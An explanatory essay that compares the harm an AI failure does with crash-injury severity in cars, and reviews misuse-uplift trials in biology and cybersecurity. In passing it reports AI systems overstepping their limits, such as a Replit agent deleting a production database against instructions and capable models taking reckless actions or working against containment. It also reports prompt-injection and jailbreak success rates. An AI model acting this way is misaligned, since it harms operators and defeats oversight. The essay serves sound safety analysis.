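# Why harm given a failure rises with AI capability, unlike crash injury severity

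## How often a system fails and how much harm follows

The risk a machine poses depends on how often it fails and how much damage each failure does. Car makers address the two separately, with brakes, lamps and tires that help prevent crashes, and seat belts and strong roofs that protect the people inside when a crash happens. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, said that failures in its own products were becoming less likely while the damage one could do was growing. This reflects a more general argument that the skill that makes an AI model useful also makes its remaining failures worse.

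### Expected harm

An AI system fails when it does something harmful that its developer or operator meant to prevent. A user may ask for the harmful thing, such as instructions for making a weapon, or the system may do something harmful that nobody asked for. For example, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

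The failure rate is the share of uses, or of test attempts, that end in a failure. Those two shares can differ widely because testers choose which requests to send and how many times to try. *How we contain Claude across products*, an Anthropic engineering post from May 2026, reports figures for prompt injection, an attack that slips someone else's instructions into what the model reads. On one benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5–6% of cases when the attacker had 100 adaptive attempts. The mix of requests also matters. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) compares the refusal rates of an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, with how often each topic came up in a sample of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 98% of test requests about self-harm and 85% of those for sexual content,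 but sexual content came up more than a hundred times as often as self-harm in the real conversations.

Harm given a failure is the average harm done once a failure has happened, leaving aside how often failures happen. Multiplying the pieces gives expected harm:

expected harm = number of uses × failure rate × harm given a failure

Suppose people use a model a million times, one use in 10,000 fails, and the average failure costs $200. That makes 100 failures and $20,000 of expected harm. A new version fails half as often, so a million uses produce 50 failures. If the average failure still costs $200, expected harm drops to $10,000. If it now costs $600, expected harm rises to $30,000. If people use the new version twice as much, either figure doubles.

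Rabanser and colleagues take their version of the formula from Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 formulation of risk. A known weakness of the formula is that it gives an average, which can be the same for many small losses as for one disaster. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could otherwise get a respectable score.

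### Crash avoidance and crashworthiness

Crash avoidance covers vehicle features that make a crash less likely, such as automatic braking. Crashworthiness is how well a vehicle protects people in a crash of a given kind and speed. Because the kind and speed are fixed, a laboratory can measure crashworthiness by running cars into a barrier, without knowing how often such cars crash on the road.

The U.S. Code defines motor vehicle safety as protecting the public against both unreasonable risk of accidents and unreasonable risk of death or injury when an accident occurs. Its separate definition of crashworthiness, in *49 USC 32301*, covers only the second risk, and only for the vehicle's own passengers.

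The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) uses the same distinction to number its standards. In NHTSA's *Quick Reference Guide (2010 Version) to Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2011), the 100 series includes brakes, lamps, tires and electronic stability control, while the 200 series includes head restraints, seat belts, side-impact protection and roof strength. Fuel leaks and flammable interiors fall under a separate 300 series. The agency can rewrite one group without changing the others. To adapt its rules to self-driving vehicles without manual controls, it opened a proceeding on the "crash avoidance (100 Series)" standards in 2019, then limited a separate proposal, *Occupant Protection for Automated Driving Systems* (2020), to the crashworthiness standards. The final rule, published in the Federal Register as *Occupant Protection for Vehicles With Automated Driving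 Systems* (2022), also amends the "crashworthiness" standards of the 200 series.

The two properties are mostly independent in the car itself, although a regulator's filing system does not prove this. A head restraint does not change the stopping distance, and better brakes do not weaken the roof. When the two do interact, the effect is often helpful, because brakes that act too late to prevent a crash can still lower its speed.

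### Counting failures and grading them

For AI, the nearest counterpart to crash avoidance is a low failure rate, which most safety testing measures. Researchers send a model harmful requests and count the refusals, or give it tasks and count the times it breaks a rule. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for where the levels fell. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of the attack success rate, the standard measure of how often an attacker gets past a model's defenses. That measure counts a vague paragraph about a poison and a working recipe for it as one success each.

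A few groups have begun to measure both quantities. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 open-ended queries on hazardous biology and chemistry to each of twelve commercial models. They recorded how often each model gave no usable answer, and scored the remaining answers from 0 to 100 for how much they would help someone act on them. Multiplying the compliance rate by the average score gives expected harm per query, which is the formula above without the number of uses. Neither number is enough to judge a model's risk by itself. The severity score covers only the answers a model gave, so a model that nearly always refuses can have the same score as one that nearly always complies.

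The severity scores reported by Jin and colleagues did not fall across 41 months of model releases. This is some evidence that safety work has focused on the failure rate without changing harm given a failure. It is weak evidence that this harm is rising, because the scores stayed within an 8.6-point range. The grader was an AI model that marked answers 18.4 points more severely than three human experts did, so Jin and colleagues use the scores to rank models and make no claim about absolute risk.

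Rabanser and colleagues applied the same multiplication to agents, and their results give the argument less support. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, for rule violations in a simulated customer-service job. The newest models broke the rules much less often. Most violations were of low or moderate severity. The researchers also treat severity, like the rest of reliability, as independent of capability, so a very capable system can be unreliable and a weaker one can be dependable within its limits. If severity were independent of capability in general, the harm given a failure would not rise as systems became more capable.

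I would not be safe to read that much into it, however, because the test puts a ceiling on harm.

The severity weights are 0.25 for a low violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one, so the worst act counts only four times as much as the mildest. The simulated job is handling airline bookings and refunds, where a failure means a wrong charge or an exposed customer record. A more capable model could do little more harm than that in this job.

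### Agents, access and the "blast radius"

Capability is how well a model performs difficult tasks, whatever their purpose. An agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or sending messages. Its access is the files, networks, credentials, tools and running time that people have given it. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. Containment means the measures that limit what an agent can reach or affect. One form of containment is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which the agent runs.

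In a May 2026 post, Anthropic's engineers apply these ideas to the company's own practice. They write that a year earlier they would have rejected giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access had since become routine. They divide the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage one could do, which they call the blast radius. Safeguards and training have "steadily driven down" the likelihood, they write, while the blast radius "only grows as capabilities and access expand". In April 2026, the company had judged the blast radius of one model, Claude Mythos Preview, too high for it to ship.

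The blast radius is the most damage a failure could do, whereas harm given a failure is an average, so the blast radius can rise while the typical failure stays trivial. Anthropic also names two causes together, capability and access. People grant access, and a company that gives an agent the passwords to its servers increases the potential harm even if the model is no more capable than last year's. For the argument about capability to hold, harm must rise when access stays the same.

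Anthropic had made much the same case a month earlier in the system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and risks) for Mythos Preview. It called the model its best-aligned to date, meaning roughly that the model came closest to behaving as its developers intended, but also said that the model likely posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. Anthropic explained this by comparing the model to a mountaineering guide. A seasoned guide may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in greater danger, because people hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs.

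That analogy, like much of the reasoning around it, is mostly about access. The card lists three ways capability raises risk: a capable model can cause greater harm when it acts on bad intentions or a dangerous misunderstanding, it often uses methods that ordinary users find hard to follow, and people give it more freedom and watch it less. Only the first is plainly about doing more damage with the same access. The card also reports that reckless actions were unusually rare but tended to have more dramatic consequences than those of earlier models. This finding is based on a few dozen significant incidents inside the company, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. The companion document, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models".

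Two outside commentaries discuss the system card's point. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* condenses it to the claim that more capable models can do more harm if they fail. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds that such a model will probably have more important work and less supervision when something goes wrong. In January 2026, before the card appeared, Yu and colleagues made the related observation that GPT-5 outperforms the much older GPT-2 but may count as less safe, since it can help with things like weapon design that GPT-2 could not.

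### The argument in steps

Set beside the case of cars, the argument runs as follows.

1. Expected harm is the product of uses, failure rate and harm given a failure. A lower failure rate reduces it only if the other two do not rise enough to cancel the gain.
2. In cars, engineers can improve crash avoidance without making crashworthiness worse.
3. In AI, general capability raises harm given a failure by three routes. A more capable model gives more uplift to people who misuse it, uplift being how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the other means available. It can do more damage with the same access. And it is better at acting against its containment.
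4. Developers want general capability because it makes models useful, so they will not hold it down merely to keep failures mild.
5. The limit on harm may therefore have to come from outside the model.

The last step does not follow from the first four alone. Someone could accept those four and reply that developers should build the limit into the model, for instance by removing particular dangerous knowledge while leaving general skill intact. Anthropic's engineers write that training and similar measures shape what an agent tends to do, "not what it is theoretically capable of doing". That is a good reason not to treat a model's tendencies as a hard limit, but it does not settle whether a developer can remove a specific ability.

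The third route also casts doubt on the conclusion. If capability helps a model get around its containment, it weakens the outside limits too, so a sandbox that held last year's model may not hold the next one.

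## What sets injury severity in a car crash

The comparison with AI holds only if engineers can make a car better at avoiding crashes without making its crashes more harmful. Whether they can depends on what causes injuries in a crash and how much brakes and sensors affect those causes.

### How a crash injures people

A car's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. For a 1,500 kg car, that is about 145 kilojoules at 50 km/h and 580 at 100 km/h, so doubling the speed quadruples the energy. In a crash, the car loses most of this energy in around a tenth of a second, mainly by bending its own metal and the metal of whatever it hits.

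When a car crashes, something has to slow down the people inside it. The standard measure of how much they slow is delta-v, the change in the vehicle's velocity during the crash. A car that hits a solid wall at 50 km/h and stops has a delta-v of 50 km/h.

Injury severity also depends on the distance over which the body slows. A body that slows evenly from speed v to a stop over a distance d decelerates at v²/(2d). Stopping from 50 km/h over 60 centimeters takes about 0.09 seconds, at roughly 16 times the acceleration of gravity (16 g). Stopping over 5 centimeters takes about 0.007 seconds, at nearly 200 g. For a 75 kg person, the average force is about 12,000 newtons over the longer distance and about 145,000 newtons over the shorter one.

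Much of a car's protective design increases the distance over which people stop. The front end, or crumple zone, folds up so that the cabin slows over half a meter or more. The cabin has to stay rigid, because a collapsing cabin can crush people even if it slows gently. The occupants keep moving at the original speed until something holds them. A seat belt starts slowing them while the front end is still folding, so they get the cabin's stopping distance plus a little more as the belt stretches. A driver without a belt hits the steering wheel after the cabin has lost most of its speed, then stops within centimeters. An airbag gives the head and chest some extra stopping distance and spreads the force over a larger area.

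Delta-v depends on the speeds and masses in the collision. Crumple zones, belts and airbags don't change it much, but they affect how much injury a given delta-v causes.

### Injury risk at different speeds

Researchers estimate the link between delta-v and injury from records of real crashes. For NHTSA, Wang (2022), in *MAIS(05/08) Injury Probability Curves as Functions of Delta V*, fitted curves to U.S. crashes from 2010 to 2015. Wang grades each person by their worst injury on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (untreatable). In a frontal crash with a delta-v of D miles per hour, the probability of death or an injury of at least level 3 (serious) is

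p = 1 / (1 + e^(6.977 − 0.162 D))

The table gives Wang's results for frontal crashes at four speeds.

| Delta-v | No injury | Serious injury or worse | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 45% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| 30 mph | 26% | 11% | 1.3% |
| 40 mph | 13% | 38% | 6.0% |
| 50 mph | 6% | 75% | 23% |

The energy rises fourfold between 20 and 40 mph, but the risk of death rises about 22-fold. *Speed and injury*, a fact page from the British road safety charity Brake, states that the risk of injury "increases exponentially with impact speed". Wang's formula is nearly exponential at low speeds, where the risk of serious injury doubles with roughly every 4 mph. The rise has to level off at higher speeds because a probability cannot exceed 1.

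The danger of a crash rises gradually with speed, so any threshold is a choice. Most studies of safe speeds use a 10% risk of fatal or serious injury as the threshold, according to the Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025), a British review. Wang's curve for frontal crashes reaches 10% at a delta-v of just under 30 mph.

The exact percentages call for some caution because delta-v is the only predictor, so each one averages over people of different ages, with and without belts. The data cover only crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing, and Wang could analyze only 36.5% of the people in frontal crashes because records were missing. A sample of milder crashes or older cars might give different numbers.

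### Two cars of different mass

Suppose that a 1,500 kg car and a 2,500 kg car meet head-on, each at 50 km/h, and stick together. Their closing speed is 100 km/h. Total momentum, which is mass times velocity summed over both cars, is the same before and after the crash. If the heavier car's direction counts as positive, the total is 2,500 × 50 − 1,500 × 50 = 50,000 kg·km/h. Dividing by the combined mass of 4,000 kg gives a final velocity of 12.5 km/h in the heavier car's direction.

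The heavier car therefore slows from 50 to 12.5 km/h, a delta-v of 37.5 km/h. The lighter car goes from 50 km/h one way to 12.5 km/h the other way, a delta-v of 62.5 km/h. In general, each car's delta-v is the closing speed times the other car's share of the total mass. The two delta-v values would be the same if either car were parked and the other hit it at 100 km/h.

The values are about 39 and 23 miles per hour. On Wang's frontal curve, people in the lighter car have a 34% risk of serious injury or worse and a 5.1% risk of death. The risks in the heavier car are 3.7% and 0.4%.

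Injury severity depends on how fast the cars are closing at the moment of contact, what they weigh and how well they protect the people inside. Crash-avoidance features such as sensors and brakes can affect severity only by changing how the cars meet, above all the closing speed.

### What a crash test holds fixed

In the U.S. government's frontal crash rating test, a cable tows the car into a rigid barrier at 35 mph, and dummies fitted with sensors record the forces on the head, chest and legs. The test doesn't use the car's own brakes or cameras, so a car with excellent automatic braking can get the same score as a car with none. An AI evaluation can similarly assume that a safeguard has failed and measure only what follows.

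The barrier test also doesn't account for the other vehicle's mass. A wall does not move, so a light car and a heavy car both have a delta-v of about 35 mph, or slightly more if they bounce back. If they hit each other, the light car would have a much larger delta-v than the heavy one. Equal scores therefore do not mean that a small car protects its driver as well as a large one does on the road.

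When crash tests use only one speed, manufacturers can tune belts and airbags to the test, even though many severe injuries happen in slower crashes. The score is a good measure of protection in the tested crash but a weaker guide to protection in others.

Published ratings can also combine crash avoidance with crash protection. Euro NCAP, the European organization that rates new cars for consumers, has counted automatic braking in its star rating since January 2014, according to *Real World Effects of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) by UDV, the German insurers' accident research group. In principle, a car could gain a star without protecting anyone better in a crash. But Euro NCAP tests the braking separately, by driving the car toward a dummy vehicle, so readers can still assess avoidance and protection individually.

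### What automatic braking does to the crashes that remain

Automatic emergency braking detects an obstacle ahead with cameras or radar and applies the brakes if the driver does not react enough. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) evaluates this technology by combining equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. The study is by PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and the U.S. government.

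The police reports do not show how far each car drove, so PARTS accounted for time on the road by comparing how often cars ran into the vehicle in front with how often another vehicle hit them from behind. Automatic braking should reduce only the first number, while the second mostly reflects how much people drive the car.

Measured this way, automatic braking cut front-to-rear crashes by 49.1%. A separate estimate based on actual mileage gave 50%, according to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* (PARTS) page. The reduction was 55.3% for crashes with a moderate or worse injury and 41.8% for crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. PARTS suggests that the worst crashes more often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems aren't designed to handle.

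These figures imply that a slightly larger share of front-to-rear crashes are severe when the car has the system. Of 1,000 such crashes by cars without the system, about 10 kill or seriously injure someone. Applying the two reductions leaves 509 crashes, of which almost 6 are that severe, so the severe share rises from 1.0% to a little over 1.1%. This rise depends on PARTS's statistical adjustments for things like driver age, weather and model year. In the raw counts, the severe share is slightly lower for cars with the system.

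The mix of crashes also appears to change in the German data. In UDV's comparison of rear-end collisions, a vehicle had cut in suddenly in 9% of those without automatic braking and 20% of those with it. Cut-ins leave little distance for braking, so the system prevents a smaller share of these collisions, and they make up more of those that remain.

Harm given a failure is an average over the failures that remain. The brakes have removed many of the easier cases, which can raise that average even if every kind of failure is exactly as harmful as before. The average need not rise if a system prevents a larger share of the severe failures than of the mild ones. The most complete lane-keeping systems that PARTS studied cut single-vehicle road departures by about 4% and the fatal or serious ones by about 12%, although the difference between injury levels was not statistically significant.

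Automatic braking also makes some crashes milder, which lowers average severity. PARTS cannot separate these milder crashes from avoided ones, but track tests can. For *Progression of Automatic Emergency Braking Technology* (2024), the American Automobile Association drove older and newer versions of three SUVs at a stationary dummy car, five times each at 12, 25 and 35 mph. The 2017 and 2018 models avoided a collision in 23 of 45 runs, and the 2024 models avoided one in all 45.

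The older cars slowed down before most of their collisions. The 2017 Jeep Grand Cherokee, starting at 35 mph, hit the target at an average of 24.3 mph, having lost about half its kinetic energy. The 2024 Jeep could no longer avoid the target at 45 mph and hit it in all five runs, but always at under 5 mph.

If the target had been a real parked car of the same mass, delta-v would have been half the impact speed. For the 2024 Jeep, braking would have cut delta-v from about 22 mph to under 3 mph. On Wang's curve, that lowers the risk of serious injury from about 3% to about 0.1%. But none of the cars that had avoided a collision at 45 mph could do so at 55 mph.

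Evidence from real crashes is consistent with this but much more limited. UDV compared 82 German rear-end cases without automatic braking and 32 with it. Of the cars with the system, 68% braked before impact, compared with 42% of those without, and the average speed reduction was 40 km/h, compared with 10 km/h. Injuries of level 3 or above were also rarer, at 2% compared with 9%. Only the difference in the share of cars that braked was statistically significant, and the cars with the system were about three years newer on average, so other improvements may explain part of the gap.

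Better crash avoidance does not seem to make cars protect their occupants any less. It changes which crashes happen and lowers the speed of some that it fails to prevent.

### Mass, engine power and speed

Avoiding crashes is only one of the things a car can do well. Buyers also pay for size, towing ability and acceleration, and harm depends partly on those.

Mass is the clearest exception. The European Commission notes that when a heavy and a light vehicle collide, the people in the light one are "far more at risk" of severe injury. In the two-car example, if both cars weighed 2,000 kg, each would have a delta-v of 50 km/h (31 mph), and each driver would have a 1.5% risk of death on Wang's curve. That is about 3 deaths per 100 such crashes with only a driver in each car. With cars of 1,500 and 2,500 kg, there would be about 5.5 deaths per 100 crashes, though the total mass and closing speed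 are the same. The extra weight lowers the risk to the heavier car's driver but raises the other driver's risk by more. A legal definition of crashworthiness that covers only a vehicle's own passengers leaves out the added risk to the other driver.

A car's weight has little effect on how severely it injures a pedestrian, because any car is much heavier than a person. A 1,500 kg car that hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h and carries them along changes their speed by about 47.6 km/h, compared with 48.5 km/h for a 2,500 kg car. Impact speed and the shape of the car matter more. Monfort and Mueller (2025), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, used 202 recent crashes to estimate injury risk from both impact speed and the height of the car's front end.

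The AAA Foundation, a traffic safety research charity, used U.S. crashes from the 1990s to estimate that a pedestrian's average risk of death is 10% at an impact speed of 23 mph, 50% at 42 mph and 90% at 58 mph. For people inside a car, Wang estimates a 0.4% risk of death at a delta-v of 23 mph. The two estimates use data from different years and different kinds of records, so the comparison is rough, but the more than 20-fold difference gives some idea of how much a car's structure, belts and airbags protect its occupants.

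Older estimates for pedestrians are higher still. Ashton and Mackay's 1979 figures, which the European Commission reproduces, give an 85% risk of death at 64 km/h (40 mph). Part of the difference may come from incomplete crash records. The European Transport Safety Council's *The mathematical relation between collision risk and speed* notes that records of less severe collisions are much less complete. If mild cases are missing, any given speed looks deadlier than it is.

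Automatic braking has so far helped pedestrians and cyclists less than people in cars. PARTS found that the version that detects pedestrians cut frontal crashes with people outside vehicles by 8.5%, and fatal or serious ones by 10%.

The best-known account of how average traffic speed on a road affects crashes is the power model of the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson. If average speed changes from V₀ to V₁, the model multiplies the number of injury crashes by (V₁/V₀)², severe crashes by (V₁/V₀)³ and fatal crashes by (V₁/V₀)⁴. According to the Global Road Safety Facility's *Speed Management Tool*, a 1% increase in speed means about 2% more injury crashes, 3% more severe ones and 4% more fatal ones.

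These totals combine two effects, since faster traffic crashes both more often and harder. Dividing one total by another helps separate them. If average speed rises by 10%, the model gives 21% more injury crashes and 46% more fatal ones. The fatal share of injury crashes therefore grows by 21%, which is an increase in harm given a crash.

Nilsson derived the model from changes to rural speed limits in Sweden between 1967 and 1972. Nilsson's thesis, *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model* (2004), found that it fitted injury crashes and fatal crashes but underestimated the effect on the number of people killed. Later researchers have revised the model. Elvik (2009), in *The Power Model of the relationship between speed and road safety*, analyzed 526 estimates from 115 studies and judged it a good description, with separate versions for urban and rural roads.

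More recently Elvik and colleagues moved to an exponential model, which the Global Road Safety Facility now uses. Under the power model, slowing traffic from 100 to 80 km/h has the same proportional effect as slowing it from 50 to 40, because both are cuts of 20%. Under an exponential model the effect depends on the size of the cut in km/h, so slowing from 100 to 80 has a larger proportional effect. The revisions change the estimated effect of speed on a given road, but in all of them faster traffic means more deaths.

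Engine power raises harm only by increasing speed. Ignoring losses, an engine that delivers power P for a time t accelerates a car of mass m from rest to a speed of √(2Pt/m). Doubling the power gives 41% more speed after the same time, and twice the kinetic energy. The extra power adds to harm only if the driver uses it, whereas a heavy car brings its full mass to a collision however carefully it is driven.

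Better crash avoidance does not make a crash of a given kind and speed any worse, but injury severity does depend on a car's performance more generally. General capability in an AI model is more like engine power than automatic braking, because people want it for the work it does, and safety is a separate question.

A car's structure also does not respond to attempts to protect people, even if the car is powerful or heavy. Drivers may respond, for example by going faster in a car that feels safe, which can cancel some of a safety feature's benefit. But installing an airbag does not change how the steel folds, and a stronger engine gives a car no more ability to unfasten a seat belt. If a belt holds in a 35 mph barrier test, engineers can expect it to hold when the same car hits the same barrier at that speed again.

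## More help to people who misuse the model

The first way AI capability can lead to harm is through a user who asks a model for help with something harmful and gets it because the safeguards fail. The amount of harm depends on how good the help is and how well the person could have managed without it.

### Uplift as a difference between two groups

To measure uplift, researchers recruit people of similar skill and set them the same task. Half can use a model as well as the internet, and the other half can use only the internet. If chance decides who gets the model, the study is a randomized controlled trial. The simplest measure is then

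uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

Suppose 6% of people can do a harmful task with a search engine. A weak model answers every request but adds nothing to what a search would find, so the success rate stays at 6% and the uplift is zero. A refusal test would still count every answer as a failure. Uplift can also be negative, because wrong answers waste time. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, argue that a plausible but wrong answer can hold a misuser back more than a refusal, because a refusal prompts people to look elsewhere.

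For a weak model, then, harm given a failure can be close to zero however often the model complies with harmful requests. That harm can rise only once the model gives help that people can't easily get elsewhere. This is true almost by definition, but it is harder to establish how much uplift has actually risen.

Many studies report uplift as an odds ratio, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The number of extra successes a given ratio implies depends on the starting success rate. Multiplying the odds by 4.7 raises a 1% success rate to about 4.5%, and a 10% rate to about 34%.

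A trial's design also affects its results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such studies, notes that access to several models may raise participants' performance, because they can check one model against another, while safeguards may lower it. A trial meant to measure the harm given a failure should therefore test the model with its safeguards off.

### How harmful the answers are

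Grading what models write when they fail is cheaper than running a trial. HarmProfile, published by Ma and colleagues in August 2026, collects 80,539 harmful outputs from 23 models in 15 categories, from weapons to copyright infringement. Each model's harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and averages a grade from an automatic scorer with a win rate. The win rate is how often a second AI model judged the model's outputs more harmful than those of rival models.

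Ma and colleagues then compared these scores with each model's rating on LMArena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers. Harmfulness rose only weakly with capability (r = 0.35, p = 0.149). If the two were unrelated, a sample of this size would show a correlation at least that strong about 15% of the time. The breadth, or variety, of the harmful content rose more clearly (r = 0.55, p = 0.018). Judging by the p-values, the comparison covered only about 18 models. Capability was associated with about 12% of the variation in harmfulness and 30% of the variation in breadth (the squared correlations), which leaves plenty of room for other influences, such as whether a developer removed dangerous knowledge in training.

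Comparing models from one developer removes some of those influences. In the Qwen 3.5 family, harmfulness was 0.40 for the model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and 0.66 for the one with 27 billion. It was no higher in the larger models, at 0.61 for 35 billion and 0.63 for 122 billion. The two largest models use only some of their parameters at a time, and Ma and colleagues suggest that the number in use matters more for harmfulness than the total. That does not fit all four results, because the 35-billion model uses about 3 billion at a time yet scored far above the 9-billion model, which uses all of its parameters.

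HarmProfile has no comparison group, so it can't measure uplift. An AI judge can pick which of two texts looks more harmful, but that doesn't show whether the instructions work or are already on the web. Half the score also depends on which other models a model was compared with. Given these limits and the nearly flat severity scores that Jin and colleagues found over 41 months, the evidence that a failure gets worse as models improve is modest.

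Bypassing a model's safeguards can also make it perform worse, which makes it less useful to a misuser. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that this loss averaged 33.1% of benchmark performance for Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, but only 7.7% for the much more capable Opus 4.6. A misuser therefore gets more help from Opus 4.6, both because it is more capable to begin with and because it keeps more of its capability. People had come to expect a large loss after earlier studies by Souly and colleagues (2024) and Nikolić and colleagues (2025), with losses reaching 92% in Nikolić's tests.

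### Trials that end with a written answer

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had a Claude model without safeguards. Biodefense experts graded the plans. People with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. A 2023 study with a similar design, using the models of that time, found no significant difference.

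The argument predicts this kind of change, but the evidence comes from few people. Each group had 8 to 10 members, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). The institute looked for trials of this kind at seven AI companies and found one only at Anthropic.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* provides evidence from outside the companies. Non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If one in ten people could do this using only the internet, that ratio would mean about one in three could do it with a model.

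Zhang and colleagues tested 57 biology novices on eight sets of computer-based problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices had several mid-2025 models, and the rest had only the internet. The models multiplied average accuracy by about three and a half, from about 5% to just over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, not of accuracies. On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet.

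The models made no clear difference on one of the eight sets, a virology design problem, where the average score was 0.53 with them and 0.58 without. The researchers had given everyone the published paper that explains the method, and they think this meant participants had to read rather than search for information. If they are right, part of the uplift on the other sets came from finding and sorting public information, and people who already had the right document would gain less. The evidence is a little less clear because the researchers also left out part of the instructions by mistake and some models refused to help.

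The novices often did worse than the models did alone. On a molecular biology test, they averaged 0.25 with a model's help, while the best model by itself scored 0.49. So how well the user uses the model can limit the harm. A person who learned when to trust the model could get more out of it, which would raise harm given a failure even if the model stayed the same.

### Trials in the laboratory

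Someone with a correct protocol may still be unable to make a working virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much models help novices with physical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use models plus the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks that together represented the steps needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence.

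The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks, which four people with models (5.2%) and five people without them (6.6%) achieved. Neither this difference nor the difference on any individual task was statistically significant. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). People with models also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish.

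After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks. They estimated that a model makes people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Those models may therefore have hindered people slightly, made no difference, or a bit more than doubled their chance of success, but a much larger effect is unlikely.

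The null result on the main outcome is weak evidence against uplift. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Experts and experienced forecasters also overestimated the novices, predicting success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them.

Smaller laboratory trials had the opposite problem of tasks that were too easy. In a 2024 pilot with eight people, Anthropic saw no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well at the fairly basic tasks. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, volunteers without AI also completed most of the protocol. A trial can detect uplift only if the task is hard enough for many people to fail without a model and easy enough for some to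 succeed with one.

The chat records from Hong's trial help explain why good advice did not produce more successes. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models made their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it.

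People who used the models more did not succeed more often at growing cells, either. But the UK AI Security Institute reports that in its own laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed. Neither result shows whether more use helps, because more motivated people may both use a model more and work harder, while people who are stuck may also use it more.

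Hong and colleagues caution against treating their trial as a worst-case estimate. The models date from mid-2025, and a misuser might have more practice with them than a novice with four hours of training. But the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which a misuser would have to find or build. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real-world effect.

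### Trials in computer security

Physical skill matters much less in computer security. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial for the UK AI Security Institute in which 157 participants attempted simulated attacks made up of several linked steps. Half of them had models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

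Most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant. In the easiest attack, novices with AI had a completion rate 18 percentage points higher than novices without it. The difference was 5 points for people with a technical background. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without a model. Novices benefited most in the first steps, and Aguirre and colleagues think the models gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue.

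Safeguards were active in at least some of these conversations. The model refused at least one request from half of the people with AI, and 40% of those people had to follow up three or more times. The trial's result therefore reflects both the failure rate and harm given a failure, so it probably understates the help a person would get once the safeguards had failed.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) later gave the same challenges to agents available in April 2026, which solved every one in under an hour with little human guidance. They did not compare novices with and without the agents, but almost no one had solved the harder challenges before, so a novice who could get an agent running would gain a lot. The user's lack of skill, which limited uplift in the earlier trial, matters less when the model carries out the steps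 itself.

### The same test on successive models

The most direct way to learn whether uplift rises with capability would be to run the same test on several generations of models. Anthropic has come close with a test in which PhD-level biologists, none of them weapons specialists, write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders check each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports these averages.

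| Model | Participants | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |

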